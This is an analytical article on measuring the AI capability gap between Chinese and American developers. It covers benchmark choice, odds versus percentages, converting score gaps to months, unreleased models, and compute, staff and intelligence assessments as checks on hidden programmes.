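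The estimated lag also depends on when an analyst measures it. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every six months, and each one matches an American model that is six months older. The lag is six months on release day, but it grows to twelve just before the next release because American companies keep improving. An analyst who measures only on release dates will report six months, while one who averages daily measurements, as Epoch AI does, will report nine.

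If the company released a model only once a year, its daily average lag would rise to twelve months, even if each new model were still only six months behind on release. According to The Business Times, a person who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters that Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027, a year after K3. Moonshot's average lag would then grow even if K4 were as close to the frontier on release as K3 was.

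The choice of tests probably matters most. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring all models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because old tests can no longer separate the best models and new ones may be too hard to separate the weaker ones. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, as V4 Pro did in CAISI's tests, so its estimate of the lag may be too short.

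Artificial Analysis's index shows how a change of tests can affect the measured gap. In September the best open model was three points behind the leader. By late November the best Chinese model was 18 points, or 28%, behind. Less than two months earlier, newspapers had reported a gap of 3%. Between September and late November, Artificial Analysis had changed its tests and American companies had released stronger models, so the wider gap doesn't show that Chinese developers had slowed down.

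### Percentages near a test's ceiling

Percentage gaps also depend on how close the models are to a perfect score. In CAISI's tests GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 6 points on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and by 33 points on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The second gap looks more than five times as large. The odds give a different picture:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's odds ÷ V4 Pro's odds |
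|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 96%, or odds of 24 | 90%, or odds of 9 | 2.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 79%, or odds of 3.8 | 46%, or odds of 0.85 | 4.4 |

GPT-5.5's advantage was larger on ARC-AGI-2, but comparing raw percentages greatly overstates how much larger. A model scoring near 100% has little room to increase its lead. If GPT-5.5 had scored 96% on ARC-AGI-2 with the same advantage in odds, V4 Pro would have scored about 84%, and the gap would have been 12 points instead of 33.

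Odds, too, can mislead when scores are close to 100%. If 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 97%, and its odds will reflect the errors in the answer key more than its ability.

The ceiling doesn't explain Bloomberg Intelligence's 3%. If the LiveBench averages are treated as success rates, the odds of success for Anthropic's model were only about 1.2 times those for V4.1 Flash, so the two models were close on those tests. CAISI's results suggest they might have been further apart on less familiar tests, but CAISI has published no test of V4.1 Flash.

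A percentage gap on an ability scale is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. V4 Pro's 800 on CAISI's scale is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 1,000 to every score, the gap would fall to 20%, although no model's chance of solving any task would have changed. Stanford's 2.7% has the same problem if it comes from such a scale.

### One score gap, several lags

Months are easier to interpret than percentages, but an analyst who starts with a gap in scores needs a rate of progress to convert it:

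*lag in months = 12 × score gap ÷ points gained per year*

Epoch AI found that the leading models gained 14 ECI points a year after September 2024, when the first models that reason in writing before they answer appeared. Other models gained only 6 points a year. For the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models, the formula gives:

| Assumed progress | Lag for a gap of 8 points |
|---|---|
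| 6 points a year | 16 months |
| 14 points a year | 7 months |
| 28 points a year | 3.4 months |

The last rate is hypothetical and shows the effect of progress doubling. At the actual rate of 14 points a year, the formula gives a gap of seven months, while Epoch AI's matching method gave four from the same scores. Epoch AI's margin of error puts the gap between 7 and 11 points, or six to more than nine months at that rate. An analyst could therefore get either four or nine months from the same data without making an arithmetic error.

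The right rate of progress depends on the question. An analyst needs the past American rate to find out how old the equivalent American model is, and a Chinese company's own future rate to estimate when that company will reach today's American level. The future rate is much harder to know.

Mozilla's figures show how different the answers can be. It calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At the closed models' rate, a lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling. Open models would therefore reach the closed models' current level in about three months but, if both trends continued, would take about eleven months to catch up with the moving frontier. Ten weeks after Mozilla's report, Tom's Hardware projected that the gap would widen to as much as nine months. Both projections are extrapolations, and the American rule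 on rented chips came into force between them.

A change in the rate of progress can also make two analysts disagree about the trend. If American progress sped up from 14 to 21 points a year and China stayed seven months behind, the gap would grow from about 8 points to about 12. An analyst measuring in points could report that China was falling behind while another measuring in months reported no change, and both would be correct.

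### What developers have not released

All the measurements in the table compare models that outsiders could test. Developers may have better ones, and American companies sometimes do. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from most customers. UK AISI, which did test it, says it is one of two models responsible for some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had observed. A foreign analyst who could use only Anthropic's public products would have underestimated the company's capabilities.

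Mathematics provides other examples. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 papers written by a model it had not released. Epoch AI lists a Google DeepMind system called AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased. Epoch AI says leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the gap it measures may be too small.

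What matters for the real lag is whether one side holds back more than the other:

*lag between the best models = lag between released models + America's unreleased lead − China's unreleased lead*

A country's unreleased lead is the number of months by which its best internal model is ahead of its best released one. Suppose China's best released model is seven months behind America's. If the unreleased lead is three months for American companies and one month for Chinese companies, China's real lag is nine months. If those leads are swapped, the lag is five months. China would be level only if its unreleased lead were seven months longer than America's.

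There is little evidence that Chinese developers have a reserve of that size. A company might keep its best work closed, so one check is to compare open models with those offered as a service without published weights. In Epoch AI's data from late May, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on the ECI, below the open Kimi K2.6. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba's newer Qwen 4 is also closed and has been less well received, and the leading Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index in November was open. Closed Chinese models have not been noticeably better than open ones, but they are still public products, so the comparison doesn't rule out a better model that no customer can use.

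Delayed models don't point to a large reserve either. According to The Business Times, Z.ai designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters and had hoped to finish training it by the end of the year. So in late November the company was behind schedule on an unfinished model rather than hiding a finished one. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent also expected its next model to be late. Z.ai may already have had an early version of GLM-5.5 that was better than anything it had released, but outsiders have no test results for it.

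Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release their best models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company with little revenue needs customers and investors to notice its progress, though it may also lack enough computers to serve a large model to the public.

Later releases provide a rough check on earlier guesses. Moonshot published major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. If in January it had been hiding a model a year ahead of Kimi K2.5, and meant to sell it eventually, July would have been an obvious time to release it. But K3, the July model, was still well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks. This reasoning works for companies that want to sell their models, but not for a state laboratory that never intends to.

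Very little is public about military versions. Carlos Perez of TrustedSec says that China operates models outsiders can't see, but he describes none of them. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, which found that DeepSeek's technology has become part of the effort to modernise military healthcare. That is evidence that the military uses DeepSeek's technology, but not that it has a special model. The best-documented military model, ChatBIT, was built on an old American one.

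A military developer could start from a public Chinese model and train it further on secret data, much as Cursor trained one on its customers' tasks. The result might be much better than the public model at planning an operation or sorting satellite images without being more capable in general. Analysts were eventually able to compare the export versions of Soviet tanks with the home versions, but they have no such comparison for Chinese military AI.

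### Computing power as an outside check

Because tests of released models can't limit what a developer has kept back, analysts need evidence about what it had to work with. Training takes a known kind of equipment in large quantities, and chips leave traces in factories, customs records and electricity supplies. The computation available for one training run is roughly:

*total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training*

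Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5. Its much less certain estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 2,000 H100s could complete a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about 84 days.

China has far more chips than that. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad, a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. That would put the total at about 3.6 million. A secret project with 100,000 of them, less than 3%, could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, nearly five times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5. The national supply of chips therefore doesn't rule out a single large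 secret training run.

A leading developer's other work is harder to hide. Researchers need chips to try out ideas, most of which fail, and to improve a model after its main training run. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate that the main run's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing falls from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rises from 5% to 55%.

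ChinaTalk compares China's rented chips with the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. To match what Anthropic had a year ago, a secret Chinese project would need about a third of the country's most useful chips. Losing those chips would affect Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese AI companies, and analysts would probably notice. The need for computing power is therefore a weak argument against a secret model that is slightly better than the public ones, but a fairly strong one against a secret programme that has overtaken the United States. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, so this conclusion rests on a rough estimate.

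Estimates of China's disadvantage in AI computing power vary widely. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China, while the Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cited implies a factor of about five. If a leading developer's computing power grows fourfold each year, a factor of five is equivalent to a lag of about 14 months, and a factor of 16 to a lag of two years. Chinese models trail American ones by much less than either figure suggests, so an analyst can't infer the lag in ability from the shortage of chips alone.

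Algorithmic progress is one reason. A training method that gets the same result with a third of the operations is as good as three times as many chips, and analysts can't see it from outside. A developer that kept such a method secret could be further ahead than analysts would estimate from its hardware. Followers also know which approaches have worked and can train on a leader's outputs. Both help a developer catch up much more than overtake, so an analyst should give them less weight when estimating whether China has secretly taken the lead.

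Rented chips also weaken the check, because an analyst who counts only chips inside China will miss them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Chinese companies can obtain those chips only by renting or smuggling them. Even specialists struggle to estimate the total. In April ChinaTalk put rented chips at more than a third of China's computing power, but by November, using a new model of the supply, it had lowered its estimate to a fifth.

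Foreign data centres are also risky for a secret state project. Their owners can see how much electricity a tenant uses and can cut it off. The US government also now requires licences for large Chinese tenants. Most of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. A developer worried about secrecy would probably prefer domestic chips and accept slower progress.

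The new American rule, if enforced, could make the check more useful. ChinaTalk calculates that stopping a tenth of China's rented computing would put the growth of its most advanced computing a little over a month behind by the end of 2028. At that rate, stopping half would put it more than five months behind. ChinaTalk doesn't estimate how this would affect model ability, and notes that Chinese companies may find other ways to get access to the chips.

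Domestic chips are the main alternative, but analysts can't count each one as equal to an Nvidia chip. Tom's Hardware gives the peak speed of Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT as 2 quadrillion operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. The chips also have to run together for months without failing. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems could do this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the real benchmark would be the performance of Chinese models trained entirely on domestic chips. Such a model would be the best available evidence of what China could build without foreign hardware, provided outsiders could confirm which chips had trained it.

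### Staff and human sources

A large secret programme would also need people. Qian reports that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, and that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. These figures don't show that China lacks talent, because it trains many excellent researchers at home. But a state staffing a secret laboratory on an American scale would have to take experienced people from companies that have few to spare, and colleagues and competitors would notice their absence.

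Staff numbers don't set a firm limit on a rival's capabilities, though. DeepSeek's models have come within months of those from much larger companies, and a small team can make an important discovery. Staff numbers are a better check for a broad programme with its own data, software and computers than for one group with a better training method.

Human sources could settle questions that analysts can't settle by counting chips or employees. The people who spoke to Reuters about Z.ai and Moonshot described the planned size of an unreleased model, the reasons for its delay and one company's private forecast of its schedule. A well-placed spy could also report an internal model's test scores. But a source in one company knows little about the others, and may exaggerate or be misinformed. An analyst should trust such a report more if it includes a prediction that outsiders can later check, such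 as a release date or a model's size.

### The American intelligence judgement

American intelligence agencies can draw on evidence of this kind, and they publish some of their conclusions each year. According to The Cipher Brief, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called China "the most capable competitor in this field" in the threat assessment it released on 18 March 2026. The office also said that Beijing aims to replace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030.

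This judgement is compatible with every estimate in the table. Calling China a competitor that hopes to take the lead implies that the United States is ahead, but the wording would fit a lag of either three months or two years. The assessment also came out before V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it can't be used to check the tests of those models.

Much of the assessment is about the state rather than its models. The Cipher Brief says the assessment describes a coordinated national strategy, and its article points to autonomous drones and the use of civilian companies in military modernisation. These affect what China can field, which benchmark scores barely measure. But the 2030 target is a statement of intent. Qian argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements partly because official plans are easier to find than evidence of results.

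If the agencies had firm evidence of a hidden Chinese model better than any in the United States, "most capable competitor" would be a surprisingly mild description. But public assessments leave out classified details, so readers can't tell whether the agencies had found no such model or had no source who would have known about one.
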